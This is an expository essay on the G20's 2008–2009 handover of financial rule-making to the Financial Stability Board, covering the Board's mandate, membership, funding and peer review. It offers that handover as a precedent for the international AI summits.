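# The G20's handover of financial rule-making to the Financial Stability Board as a precedent for the AI summits

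## The financial crisis of 2008, the rule-making bodies and the AI summits

The Financial Stability Board is an international body in Basel, Switzerland, that coordinates national financial authorities and the committees that write rules for banks, insurers and markets. The leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, set it up in April 2009 in place of a smaller body, as part of their response to the 2008 financial crisis. The leaders set tasks and deadlines, left the drafting of the new financial rules to technical bodies, and had those bodies report back. Governments have held a series of summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, and the G20's arrangement is a precedent to compare them with, because AI is also a technical subject that crosses borders and has no world regulator.

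### What failed in 2008

The crisis began in August 2007 and was at its worst in the autumn of 2008, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. G20 leaders met for the first time that November, in Washington, and gave their view of the causes in their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008). They wrote that investors had chased higher yields without looking properly at the risks, lenders had weak standards, financial products had become opaque, and there was too much borrowed money in the system. They also blamed regulators in some advanced countries for failing to keep pace with financial innovation or to consider how their domestic decisions would affect the wider system.

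The banks entered the crisis with too much leverage (debt relative to their owners' money) and too little liquidity (cash, or assets they could quickly sell for cash), according to the *History of the Basel Committee* by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international committee of bank supervisors.

Most countries had some means of dealing with a bank failing at home, but no good way of dealing with one failing in many countries at once. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) reviews four such cases.

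Lehman consisted of 2,985 legal entities operating in some 50 countries, and its holding company managed the group's cash. When the holding company filed for bankruptcy, Lehman's London investment firm lost its source of money and failed too. Its American brokerage lasted a little longer because the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to it while Barclays bought parts of the business. Insolvency officials in Switzerland, Japan, Singapore, Germany and elsewhere then ran separate proceedings with hardly any coordination. The New York Fed's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014) puts the number of legal jurisdictions eventually involved at more than eighty.

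Kaupthing, an Icelandic bank, had branches and subsidiaries in 13 jurisdictions and made about 70% of its 2007 operating profit outside Iceland. On 8 and 9 October 2008, the British government moved Kaupthing's online savings accounts to another bank, the German supervisor stopped payments at the German branch, and a Luxembourg court appointed administrators for the subsidiary there. Iceland's authorities could do little about this because the country's banks had outgrown its capacity to supervise or rescue them.

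Small size was only part of the problem. The supervisors of Fortis, a Belgian and Dutch group, had worked together for years but still assessed the situation differently when the run came. The two governments eventually divided the group along national lines.

The fourth case went better. Belgium, France and Luxembourg kept the bank Dexia together by jointly guaranteeing its borrowing, in shares of 60.5%, 36.5% and 3%. They had a basis for dividing the cost because public bodies already held significant stakes in Dexia. But governments usually had no such basis. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision explained that there was no international insolvency framework for financial firms and no agreement on who should bear the losses. Each national authority answered to its own taxpayers and depositors and protected them first.

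Countries also have trouble acting alone before anything has failed. A government that tightens its rules alone may lose financial firms to a country with looser ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives this "race to the bottom" as one reason countries were negotiating common standards well before 2008.

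The leaders in Washington wrote that regulation was first of all the job of national regulators, "the first line of defense against market instability". They did not conclude that the world needed a global financial regulator. But because markets were global, national regulators needed stronger international standards and had to apply them consistently. That left open who would write the standards and check that countries used them.

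### The G20 and the bodies that already existed

The G20 could hardly write the financial rules itself. It has no treaty and no secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares meetings, keeps records and tracks commitments. A different country takes the presidency each year, with help from the previous host and the next one. The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Presidents and prime ministers began meeting only when President George W. Bush invited them to Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008 (G20 Research Group, *G20 Information Centre*). The members are now 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which by the G20's own figures produce around 85% of world output. The leaders meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) cites local experts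 who say AI may be a major topic there.

A small body for pooling financial expertise, the Financial Stability Forum, already existed in 2008. Ten years earlier, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) had asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, how financial authorities might work together better. Tietmeyer (1999), in *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, found that many organisations watched some part of the financial system but none had enough information to judge the risks to the whole. He thought "sweeping institutional changes" unnecessary and proposed the Forum as a regular meeting.

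Each G7 country would send three people to the Financial Stability Forum, one each from its finance ministry, central bank and senior supervisory authority. They would meet with the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the main rule-writing committees, perhaps twice a year, and report to the G7's ministers and governors. A small secretariat would work from the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which provides research and staff support to groups of central bankers and supervisors. The Forum first met in April 1999, according to the Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB*, and the Board replaced it ten years later. Admitting emerging economies was one of the first changes the G20 leaders asked the Forum to make.

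The rules themselves came from standard-setting bodies, international committees that each cover one part of finance. The Financial Stability Board's *Standard-Setting Bodies in the Compendium* has sixteen entries, some of them for organisations with much wider duties. These are among the main ones:

| Body | Subject of its rules | Who sits on it |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Banks | Central banks and bank supervisors |
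| International Organization of Securities Commissions | Securities and futures markets | National market regulators |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors | Insurers | Insurance supervisors and regulators |
| International Accounting Standards Board | Company accounts | Members of an independent, privately funded board |
| Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures | Payment, clearing and settlement systems | Central banks |
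| Financial Action Task Force | Money laundering and terrorist financing | Governments |

All six bodies, or their direct forerunners, were at work before Lehman failed. The Basel Committee matters most to the handover. Central bank governors from a group of rich countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the collapse of a West German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt, disturbed currency markets. By 2008 it had written two complete sets of rules on bank capital. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

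### Soft law

These committees write soft law, meaning international rules that legally bind a country only if its own authorities adopt them. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with trade, where countries work within a rules-based system centred on the World Trade Organization. Financial regulators cannot sign treaties, but they can agree on a standard with their foreign counterparts and then put it through their own country's legislation or rule-making.

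The first Basel capital accord is the classic example. Capital is, roughly, the funding that comes from a bank's owners and absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. In the early 1980s, as Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts, the Committee's members worried that the big international banks had too little capital and that banks in countries with lax requirements had an unfair advantage. They published a draft in December 1987, took comments, and released the final text in July 1988 with the approval of the central bank governors. The accord set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. Risk-weighting means that a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank with risk-weighted assets of $1 billion would need at least $80 million of capital.

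Banks were legally bound by the 8% requirement only once their own country's authorities had written it into national rules, because the accord itself imposed no legal duty on them. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, virtually every country with active international banks introduced the framework, including countries that had no seat on the Committee.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Basel Committee Charter* (2018) sets out the current terms of membership. The Committee's decisions "do not have legal force", but members commit to putting its standards into domestic rules by a set date. They also agree to peer review, in which other members examine their compliance. Since 2008 these commitments have also had political backing. The Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, notes that G20 leaders have regularly committed themselves to carrying out the Basel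 standards.

Countries do depart from the text. Later Basel rules rely heavily on credit ratings, for instance, but the US version differs because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires alternatives to ratings in capital rules. Some members of Congress nevertheless complain that regulators make decisions in Basel that in effect override US law. The Congressional Research Service is not fully persuaded, and suggests that the discontent may really be with independent regulators who pursue their own priorities at home and abroad without asking Congress.

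Wide adoption is also weak evidence that a standard is good. Soft law had spread the 8% minimum around the world, and it had been in place for over fifteen years when the crisis came, but it was too weak to keep banks from having too much debt. At the height of the crisis, many people stopped believing the risk-weighted figures that banks reported.

### The AI summits

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 and produced a joint text, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. A fifth summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

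Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time; some writers say "advanced AI" instead. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies such systems. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of Bletchley. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) described them as the first two in an envisioned global network. Several institutes have since changed their names. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes policies for growth and employment in its member countries. It had a seat on the Forum in Tietmeyer's plan and later one on the Board.

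### The question, and five parts of a handover

The AI summits, like the G20, change hosts each time, and a host's officials have other work to do afterwards. The G20 had the Board to continue its work. Did the AI summits lack a similar "designated successor", meaning a body that leaders name in writing to continue a summit's work between and after summits?

"Handover" here means that the G20 leaders gave detailed rule-making to a standing body but kept the power to set its tasks, endorse its results and review its progress. The documents of 2008 and 2009 show that this handover had five parts.

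1. A written mandate with deadlines. The action plan that leaders attached to their Washington declaration had one list of tasks due by 31 March 2009, four and a half months away, and another for the medium term.
2. A standing body. The leaders wanted the Forum to admit emerging economies urgently. By April it had become the Board, with a full-time secretary general and an enlarged secretariat, as the Financial Stability Board (2009) announced.
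3. Rule-writers. The plan called on standard-setting bodies to strengthen the capital requirements for banks' securitisation business (bundling loans and selling them on to investors), and on accounting bodies to improve their guidance on valuing complex securities.
4. National authorities able to apply the rules. Among other things, the leaders wanted these authorities to review their bankruptcy laws and make sure that they could wind down a large cross-border firm in good order.
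5. Reporting back to leaders. The leaders promised to meet again by 30 April 2009 to review what had happened, and met in London on 2 April.

This list was made for the comparison with the AI summits and does not appear in any G20 document. Its weakness as a test is that it comes from the G20's own case, so the G20 is bound to meet it. An arrangement might still do useful work with only three or four of the parts, and could produce poor rules even with all five.

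Some parts of the arrangement were harder to get than others. In November 2008 the G20 leaders already had the rule-making bodies and the national authorities, as well as a small standing body they could enlarge, the Financial Stability Forum. The mandate, the deadlines and the promise to review progress were new, but the leaders only needed to agree on a text to create them.

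## How G20 leaders assigned the work in 2008 and 2009

When G20 leaders first met in November 2008, the Financial Stability Forum had been working on reforms for about a year. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors had asked the Forum in October 2007 to report by their April 2008 meeting on what caused the turmoil in credit markets and what to do about it.

### The Forum's report of April 2008

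Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, chaired the working group that wrote the report. The group's other members included central bankers, national supervisors and the chairs of several rule-writing committees. Many of the people making the recommendations would therefore also have to carry them out.

The Financial Stability Forum (2008) made 67 recommendations: 22 on banks' capital, liquidity and risk management, 13 on disclosure and valuation, 8 on credit ratings, 13 on how authorities respond to risks, and 11 on handling a financial system under stress. An annex lists each one with a responsible body and a date. For example, the Basel Committee had until July 2008 to publish draft guidance on liquidity. National supervisors had until the end of 2008 to form a supervisory college, a group of one firm's supervisors from different countries, for each of the largest global institutions.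 The Basel Committee was responsible, alone or with others, for 16 recommendations. Another 14 were for private firms alone, such as banks, investors and credit rating agencies.

The G7 ministers endorsed the report and wanted some of its steps finished within 100 days. In *The FSF's Agenda for Financial Reform*, Cornford (2008) called the report the most complete multilateral statement of the reform agenda from countries with major financial centres.

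The agenda was incomplete, though. The Forum thought cross-border cooperation between authorities had "worked satisfactorily overall", but admitted that no large cross-border institution had yet tested the arrangements. Lehman, Fortis and Kaupthing tested them within six months. The Forum also left for further study procyclicality, the tendency of financial rules and practices to make booms bigger and downturns worse.

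### The Washington Action Plan

In their declaration of 15 November 2008, the G20 leaders made their own finance ministers responsible for carrying out all the financial reforms, drawing on the work of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Forum and the standard-setting bodies. They wrote "We instruct our Finance Ministers" to begin the work, with Brazil, Britain and South Korea coordinating. For international bodies they mostly wrote "should" and occasionally "must", but never "instruct". A president can give orders to a finance minister but not to an independent body such as the International Accounting Standards Board. The ministers also had to make further recommendations on six subjects, including bankers' pay and which institutions were systemically important, meaning that their failure could endanger the whole financial system.

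The attached Action Plan had 47 actions. The leaders wanted 28 done by 31 March 2009, and the other 19 were "medium-term" with no deadline.

Most actions consist of a responsible body and a task, with the deadline in the heading above. Under "Immediate Actions by March 31, 2009", the leaders wanted the Basel Committee to study whether firms needed new "stress testing models", which estimate a firm's losses in bad conditions, and to help develop them. Another action with the same deadline reads "The FSF should expand to a broader membership of emerging economies." Some actions were much looser, such as "Definitions of capital should be harmonized", which has no responsible body or date.

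The table below sorts the 47 actions by who had the main responsibility. The division is approximate because leaders assigned some actions to several bodies.

| Main responsibility | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National or regional authorities | 19 | Review bankruptcy laws for large cross-border firms |
| The IMF or the Forum, alone or with others | 6 | Recommend ways to reduce procyclicality |
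| Accounting standard-setters, alone or with regulators | 5 | Improve guidance on valuing complex securities |
| Private firms and industry bodies | 5 | Propose unified best practices for hedge funds |
| Other standard-setting bodies | 4 | Check whether credit rating agencies follow the international code |
| Leaders themselves, or development banks | 3 | Review whether the IMF and World Bank have enough money |
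| Nobody in particular | 5 | Register credit rating agencies |

The leaders assigned the largest share of the actions to national authorities, which fit their view that regulation was primarily a national responsibility. The IMF, the Forum and the standard-setters together received 15. The leaders therefore handed only part of the plan to international bodies, although national authorities would later have to apply much of what those bodies wrote.

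The Forum's report had already covered much of the plan's technical content, including the valuation of complex securities, supervisory colleges, stress testing and capital for banks' securitisation business. The leaders added subjects outside the Forum's 67 recommendations. They wanted a review of unregulated institutions and markets, registration of credit rating agencies, and an IMF and World Bank assessment of every G20 member's financial system. They also wanted more countries in the Forum, more exchange of tax information, and changes to the IMF and World Bank. Many of these additions concerned whom the rules should cover and who should have a say in them, which a committee of experts from the main financial centres could hardly settle alone.

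### Why some counts are higher than 47

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts 95 commitments from the Washington summit, which Guebert lists in *The G20 Washington Summit Commitments*. Of these, 39 come from the main declaration and 56 from the Action Plan. The plan has 47 actions, but the Group split seven of them into multiple commitments.

The G20 Research Group splits any passage that has several instruments or goals into separate commitments (*G20 Summit Commitments by Issue*, 2015). In one action on derivatives, for example, the G20 told regulators to reduce risks, insist on electronic or exchange trading, make the market more transparent and ensure that its infrastructure could support growth. The G20 counted this as one action, but the Research Group counts it as four commitments. The Group also splits six other actions into two commitments each, so splitting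 adds nine commitments in all.

Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. The count of 95 includes general promises that no particular body could be asked to deliver, such as the leaders' determination to "enhance our cooperation". The count of 47 is a better guide to the work that leaders assigned.

### Between Washington and London

Four working groups of officials prepared the next summit. They covered regulation and transparency, international cooperation, the IMF, and the World Bank and other development banks, according to *G-20 working groups release final reports*, a Risk.net news item.

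The final report of G20 Working Group 1, *Enhancing Sound Regulation and Strengthening Transparency* (2009), is dated 25 March, eight days before the London summit. It makes 25 recommendations and suggests who could carry out and monitor each one, and by when. The group also reviewed progress on the Washington actions in its area.

The group wanted stronger capital standards, but only after the financial system had recovered, because banks that had to raise their capital during a crisis might lend less. Finance ministers and central bank governors took the same position in March. Britain, which chaired the G20 that year, recorded it in the *Progress Report on the Immediate Actions of the Washington Action Plan*, and the leaders then adopted the position in London. So officials and ministers had settled some of the difficult questions before the leaders met.

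At the London summit on 2 April 2009, the leaders published the G20's *Progress Report on the Actions of the Washington Action Plan* (2009), a 21-page table with a numbered row for each of the 47 actions. Separate columns give the action's original text, the progress so far, and the next steps agreed in London. Anyone could look up an action and see whether anything had been done about it.

A good deal of the work had been done, but much of it was unfinished. Only one action, the check on credit rating agencies, was marked "No further action at this stage". The progress column was blank for seven actions, six of them medium-term. Several bodies had met the March deadline with drafts. For example, the International Accounting Standards Board had published a proposal on off-balance-sheet entities, which banks had used to hold risky assets outside their main accounts. The board did not expect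 the new standard to take effect until 2011, but the proposal was enough because the leaders had asked accounting bodies only to "significantly advance their work".

Some of the progress also predated the Washington summit. For two of the actions on disclosure, the G20 reported that supervisors were enforcing the good practices in the Forum's April 2008 report. The technical bodies would have achieved much less in four and a half months if they had started from nothing.

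The progress report was also the G20's account of its own work, and it gave no grades. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, later scored the same 47 actions in *An assessment of the G20's initial action items* (2010), twenty months after the Washington summit.

### London turns the Forum into the Board

The leaders replaced the Forum with the Board in the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), and gave the new body eight tasks:

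1. Assess weaknesses in the financial system, and identify and oversee the action needed to deal with them.
2. Promote coordination and the exchange of information among national authorities.
3. Monitor markets and advise on what changes in them mean for regulation.
4. Advise on and monitor best practice in meeting regulatory standards.
5. Carry out joint reviews of the standard-setting bodies' policy work, so that it is timely, coordinated and without gaps.
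6. Set guidelines for supervisory colleges and support them.
7. Support planning for crises that cross borders, particularly at systemically important firms.
8. Work with the IMF on "Early Warning Exercises", which report growing risks to ministers and central bank governors.

The Financial Stability Board (2009) explained in its announcement the same day that the Forum already had the first two tasks. The other six were additions to its mandate, though not all were new. In April 2008 the Forum had recommended more supervisory colleges and closer work with the IMF. It had also planned to "encourage" joint reviews by the standard-setters. The Board was now to carry out such reviews itself. The standard-setters would report to the Board on their work but keep their independence and existing reporting lines.

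The membership changed more than the tasks did. Eleven G20 countries joined: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Spain and the European Commission joined too. The Forum had decided on this expansion in March, after the leaders requested it in Washington, and the London summit confirmed it. Members also committed to implement international financial standards and undergo regular peer reviews.

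Much else stayed the same. Draghi was chairman, and the secretariat was still in Basel.

In London, the leaders also made some decisions about the content of the rules. They agreed that hedge funds or their managers must register and disclose information to regulators. They wanted a simple limit on banks' borrowing that did not depend on risk-weighting, alongside the risk-weighted requirements. But they did not choose the numbers, and the Basel Committee was to review the minimum level of capital and make recommendations in 2010.

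They also gave dates to several tasks that had been vague in Washington. The next table follows five subjects through the three documents.

| Subject | The Forum, April 2008 | Washington, November 2008 | London, April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory colleges | For each of the largest global institutions by the end of 2008 | For all major cross-border firms by 31 March 2009 | 28 in place, the rest by June 2009 |
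| Procyclicality | Basel Committee to assess its capital rules from 2009 | IMF, Forum and others to make recommendations by 31 March 2009 | Board and others to take the recommendations forward by the end of 2009 |
| Liquidity of cross-border banks | Supervisors and central banks to look for further steps in 2008–09 | Supervisors and central banks to develop consistent approaches, no date | Basel Committee and national authorities to agree a global framework by 2010 |
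| Credit rating agencies | International code to be revised by mid-2008 | Registration, no date | Oversight, including registration, by the end of 2009 |
| Definition of capital | No recommendation | To be harmonised, no date | Guidelines by the end of 2009 |

The supervisory colleges are a reminder that setting a deadline does not guarantee the work will be done on time. The Forum had wanted colleges for the largest institutions by the end of 2008. In April 2009 the leaders were still setting a deadline for the remaining colleges, though this later deadline covered more firms.

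At the London summit, the leaders also changed who tracked the work. Britain had prepared the interim report in March, but the leaders now asked the Board and the IMF to monitor progress and report to the next meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. They asked the Financial Action Task Force and the Global Forum, which dealt with tax transparency, to help. Finance ministers were still responsible for completing the work.

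### Pittsburgh endorses the charter

The Board started work straight after the London summit and held plenary meetings in June and September. It had no charter yet and relied on what the leaders had agreed in April. At their third summit, in Pittsburgh, nearly six months after London, the leaders endorsed a charter setting out the Board's objectives, mandate, membership and procedures. The Financial Stability Board (2009) said on 25 September that the charter "formally establishes" the Board.

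On the same day, the Financial Stability Board (2009) published an interim report on what it and others had done since April, with a further report to ministers due in November. The leaders also assigned more work at the Pittsburgh summit, including a request about very large banks that eventually led to a capital surcharge.

By then the rules on bankers' pay had been through the whole process. In April 2008 the Forum recommended that regulators work with firms on the risks that pay schemes create. The leaders included pay in the Washington plan, and the Forum wrote a set of principles, which the leaders endorsed in London. The leaders also told national supervisors to ensure "significant progress" in applying the principles by that year's pay round. At Pittsburgh the Board issued more detailed standards for applying them. The process took about seventeen months, which was faster than the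 work on bank capital, for which the Basel Committee's recommendations were not due until 2010.

Britain's last progress report as G20 chair, *Progress Report on the Economic and Financial Actions* (2009), came out at St Andrews, Scotland, on 7 November. It has the same kind of table as the London report, with commitments from all three summits.

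## How the Financial Stability Board is organised and how it answers to the G20

The G20 leaders endorsed the Board's charter at Pittsburgh in September 2009 and a fuller version at Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012. The later text, *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), is still in force. Much of what it adds to the *Financial Stability Board Charter* (2009) concerns how members carry out rules they have agreed on. It explicitly gives the Board the task of promoting implementation through monitoring, peer review and disclosure. It also lets the Board itself write standards on subjects that no standard-setting body covers, and it includes an article on reporting to G20 ministers and leaders. The 2009 charter had no such article, so the Board had reported to the G20 only because the leaders instructed it to in their declarations.

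### Who has a seat

The Board's decision-making body is the Plenary, which has 70 seats (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, plus the European Union, hold 60 of them. The other ten belong to the IMF, the World Bank, the Bank for International Settlements, the OECD, five standard-setting bodies and a committee of central bank experts.

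The number of seats a country has depends on the size of its economy, its financial market activity and how it organises financial oversight. The United States has three, held by the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?* (Helleiner, 2010) lists the original allocation. In November 2014 the Financial Stability Board (2014) proposed giving five emerging economies a second seat each, and it welcomed the additional institutions in March 2015.

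| Seats | In 2009 | Since March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The G7 countries, Brazil, China, India, Russia | The same |
| Two | Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland | The same, plus Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| One | Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey | Hong Kong, Singapore |

The eleven countries in the top row have 33 of the 70 seats, although Russia's authorities have agreed not to take part in meetings for now. South Africa is the Board's only African member. The African Union belongs to the G20 but has no seat on the Board. Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong are Board members from outside the G20. About 70 other jurisdictions discuss the Board's work in six regional groups but have no say in its decisions.

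### Committees, chair and consensus

The Plenary decides by consensus and never votes. Under the Articles of Association, as amended in June 2025, a proposal passes if members have had a proper chance to object and none has (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Extra seats therefore do not give a country extra votes, but they let it send more officials to the Plenary, from which the Board normally draws its committee members.

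The Plenary met four times in the year to March 2026, twice online. A smaller steering committee guides the work between those meetings, and four standing committees do more specialised work:

- Assessment of Vulnerabilities looks for weaknesses in the financial system and proposes action.
- Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation deals with policy questions that cut across banking, insurance and markets.
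- Standards Implementation monitors what members have done and runs the peer reviews.
- Budget and Resources, which the 2012 charter added, reviews the secretariat's needs and costs.

The Plenary appoints the chair from among its representatives for three years, renewable once. Andrew Bailey, the current chair, is also governor of the Bank of England, and the Board does not pay him. When acting as chair, he owes his duty only to the Board and its members, which is a lot to expect of someone who still runs a national central bank. But because he runs one, the finance ministers he writes to as chair already deal with him. All five chairs so far have come from Europe or North America.

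### Staff, money and the host in Basel

The secretariat had 37.6 staff at the end of March 2026, counting part-time posts as fractions. The Board's costs for the year were 15.2 million Swiss francs, about nine-tenths of them for staff. The Bank for International Settlements contributed 14.9 million, or 98%, and the IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority covered the rest.

The Bank for International Settlements employs most of the Board's staff and provides offices, computer systems and meeting rooms free of charge. The Board has no assets or revenue of its own. Its funding agreement runs to January 2028 and then renews automatically for five years at a time, unless either side gives at least a year's notice.

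The Financial Stability Board had no legal form until January 2013, when it became an association under Swiss law. It had recommended this in a report to the Los Cabos summit (Financial Stability Board, 2012). As an association, it could operate under the Bank for International Settlements' existing agreement with Switzerland and get the legal immunities it needed without negotiating an agreement of its own.

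The Board can operate with such a small staff because the standard-setting bodies write most of the rules, and officials paid by national authorities sit on the committees. A new body without such members would need a much larger staff to do the same work.

### What members promise

The charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Any member may leave whenever it wants, and may stay out of a decision that conflicts with its own legal or policy framework. What member jurisdictions do instead is make five commitments:

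1. Pursue financial stability.
2. Keep their financial sectors open and transparent.
3. Implement international financial standards.
4. Undergo periodic peer reviews, which draw on public assessments by the IMF and the World Bank.
5. Take part in monitoring of what they have agreed to do. This one dates from 2012.

Helleiner points out that membership of the old Forum had carried no obligations. The IMF and World Bank assessments had also been voluntary, and by September 2008 the United States, China, Argentina and Indonesia had not begun one. In January 2010 the Board's members agreed to undergo an assessment every five years and to publish the detailed results.

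### From a request to a peer review

The charter sets no fixed procedure for handling G20 requests, but a large piece of work usually goes through six steps.

1. **Request.** Leaders or finance ministers put a task in a communiqué, the statement they publish after a meeting. At Cannes in 2011, for example, leaders wanted the Board to look at extending its measures for globally important financial firms to firms that mattered mainly at home.
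2. **Work plan.** The Plenary approves a work programme, and the chair tells the ministers what the Board intends to deliver that year. In 2015 the chair's letters reported on a "Work Plan for the Antalya Summit".
3. **Consultation.** The Board publishes a draft for comment. The Financial Stability Board's *Press* page records one from 10 November 2014, on how much capital and debt the largest banks should have available to absorb losses if they fail. G20 leaders had requested it.
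4. **Report.** The Plenary adopts the final text and the chair sends it to the G20 with a covering letter. One such letter, which the Financial Stability Board (2025) submitted to ministers in October 2025, introduced several reports, including one on cross-border payments.
5. **Endorsement.** Leaders or ministers approve the result in another communiqué. This does not make it law, but a government that ignores a rule its own president or prime minister has endorsed can expect to hear about it from the others.
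6. **Monitoring and peer review.** The Board checks what members have done, either country by country or on one subject across all of them. It completed a review of the Netherlands in November 2014. Its first review of a single subject covered the principles on bankers' pay.

The Board even asked the G20 to endorse the 2014 change in its seats, although its charter leaves decisions on membership and seats to the Plenary.

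The Board skips some of these steps for much of what it publishes. In the year to March 2026 it released 32 publications but held only one public consultation, which drew nine public responses. It still consults as part of making new policy. The Financial Stability Board's *Governance* page shows that the Board consulted in June 2026 on how financial firms should adopt AI, held an online event in July, and has since published a final report with 12 recommended practices.

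In the October 2025 letter, Bailey announced that the Board was shifting its focus from developing policy to monitoring implementation and helping with it. An interim review that the Board published with the letter found that members had not fully carried out the G20 reforms.

### From leaders to finance ministers

Helleiner argues that reporting to presidents and prime ministers gave the Board more authority than the Forum had. But the Board also reported to finance ministers from the beginning, and they now receive most of its regular reports.

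The change was gradual, as the Financial Stability Board's *Reports Delivered to the G20* shows. The Board prepared documents for two leaders' summits in 2010 and for one each year since. The page lists one letter from the Board's chair to finance ministers and central bank governors for 2017, four for 2020, and three or four a year from 2021 to 2025. In 2025 ministers received letters in February, April, July and October, and leaders received their documents in November. In the latest letter to ministers, submitted for their meetings on 31 August and 1 September, the Financial Stability Board (2026) warned about frontier AI and cyber risk.

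This is partly a return to the plan of November 2008, when leaders made their finance ministers responsible for the reforms. Ministers meet more often than leaders and know the subject better. But they are less independent judges of the Board, because their deputies sit in its Plenary and have already agreed to the reports by consensus.

### The G20 as an orchestrator

Political scientists call steering of this kind "orchestration". *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines it as enlisting an intermediary, on a voluntary basis, to pursue a shared goal. The paper contrasts this with delegation, in which a principal has hard, contract-like control over an agent. An orchestrator has only softer means, such as money, ideas and public support. In the opening chapter of *Orchestration* (2015), the same scholars write that international organisations use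 the method widely but that few people had analysed it.

*Orchestration by design* (Viola 2015), another chapter of that book, applies the idea to the G20. It compares four ways of governing, which differ in whether control is hard or soft and whether it is direct or goes through an intermediary.

| Way of governing | Control | Route | Could the G20 use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Hard | Direct | No, it has no legal authority over countries or banks |
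| Delegation | Hard | Through others | No, it cannot sign contracts or give and take away an agent's powers |
| Collaboration | Soft | Direct | Yes, members coordinated their economic stimulus in the crisis |
| Orchestration | Soft | Through others | Yes, by enlisting the Board, the IMF and the standard-setters |

Viola writes that the Board receives requests from the G20 and reports to it, but is neither legally subordinate to the G20 nor, strictly speaking, its agent. On this account, the G20's handover of financial rule-making to the Board was not delegation.

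The IMF made the same point in 2009, when the G20 asked for help checking whether its members' economic policies were compatible. The IMF described this as a request that it "may choose to accept or decline", and it accepted. Institutions usually accept such requests because the G20 can offer them money and political backing. At the London summit, for example, leaders agreed to $250 billion in loans to the IMF from individual countries, with another $250 billion to follow.

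Accounting is a harder test of soft control, because the two boards involved are largely private and have no obligation to the G20. At Pittsburgh, leaders called on the international and American accounting boards to finish bringing their standards together by June 2011. The boards took the request seriously and wrote joint progress reports to the G20, but the leaders had to extend the deadline repeatedly. Soft control got the boards to work on the problem, but it did not produce a single set of standards.

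Viola argues that governments chose orchestration because they agreed that some regulation was needed but disagreed on the details. It gave them influence over the whole field without creating an organisation that could overrule them. Viola also warns that it can let them avoid the hardest problems.

The theory describes the legal relationship well. I would not lean too heavily on the word "voluntary", though, at least for the Board.

 

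The finance ministries that help write the G20's requests also sit in the Plenary that receives them. The US Treasury, for example, partly instructs itself when it supports a request in the G20 and then helps carry it out in Basel.

### An agent of a few large states?

That overlap supports a different account, in which the Board mainly does what a few financial powers want. Helleiner traces its creation largely to American leadership. After the crisis, US officials were under heavy pressure at home to tighten financial rules, but doing so alone would have put American firms at a disadvantage, so Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, pushed for all countries to raise their standards together. Before 2007, when the United States had less to gain, insiders reported that it had argued against a stronger role for the Forum. Viola notes that financial power is concentrated in a few states,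 traditionally the United States and Britain, which have used it to shape rules and prevent strict ones.

But the Board works by consensus, so large states cannot outvote the rest, and they can block a rule more easily than they can impose one. *Designing the Financial Stability Board* (Moschella 2013) tested the idea that states, as principals, deliberately create such bodies as agents to solve problems of cooperation. This idea explained the Board's functions well, but it explained less well how much discretion the Board has or how many members it admitted. American interests largely explain why the Board was created when it was, but they explain much less about how it works.

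### Helleiner's early doubts

In 2010, Helleiner doubted that the Board had the means to do what its founders wanted. Peer review had worked at the OECD partly because a strong secretariat supported it, but the Board's staff was tiny. The charter had no penalties for members that broke their commitments. The Plenary could review a country's membership, but under the consensus rule it could hardly expel a country that objected. The Board was also supposed to coordinate standard-setters whose independence the charter protected.

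One proposed remedy was the economist Barry Eichengreen's World Financial Organization. Independent panels would judge whether a country was following the standards, and if it was not, other members could restrict its banks' business. Helleiner thought governments might refuse to accept this much outside power. The Board still has no comparable authority.

Several of the doubts still apply. The secretariat has fewer than 40 people, and the commitments have no legal force. Russia's position also fits Helleiner's point about expulsion, since its authorities stay away by agreement but its finance ministry and central bank are still listed as members.

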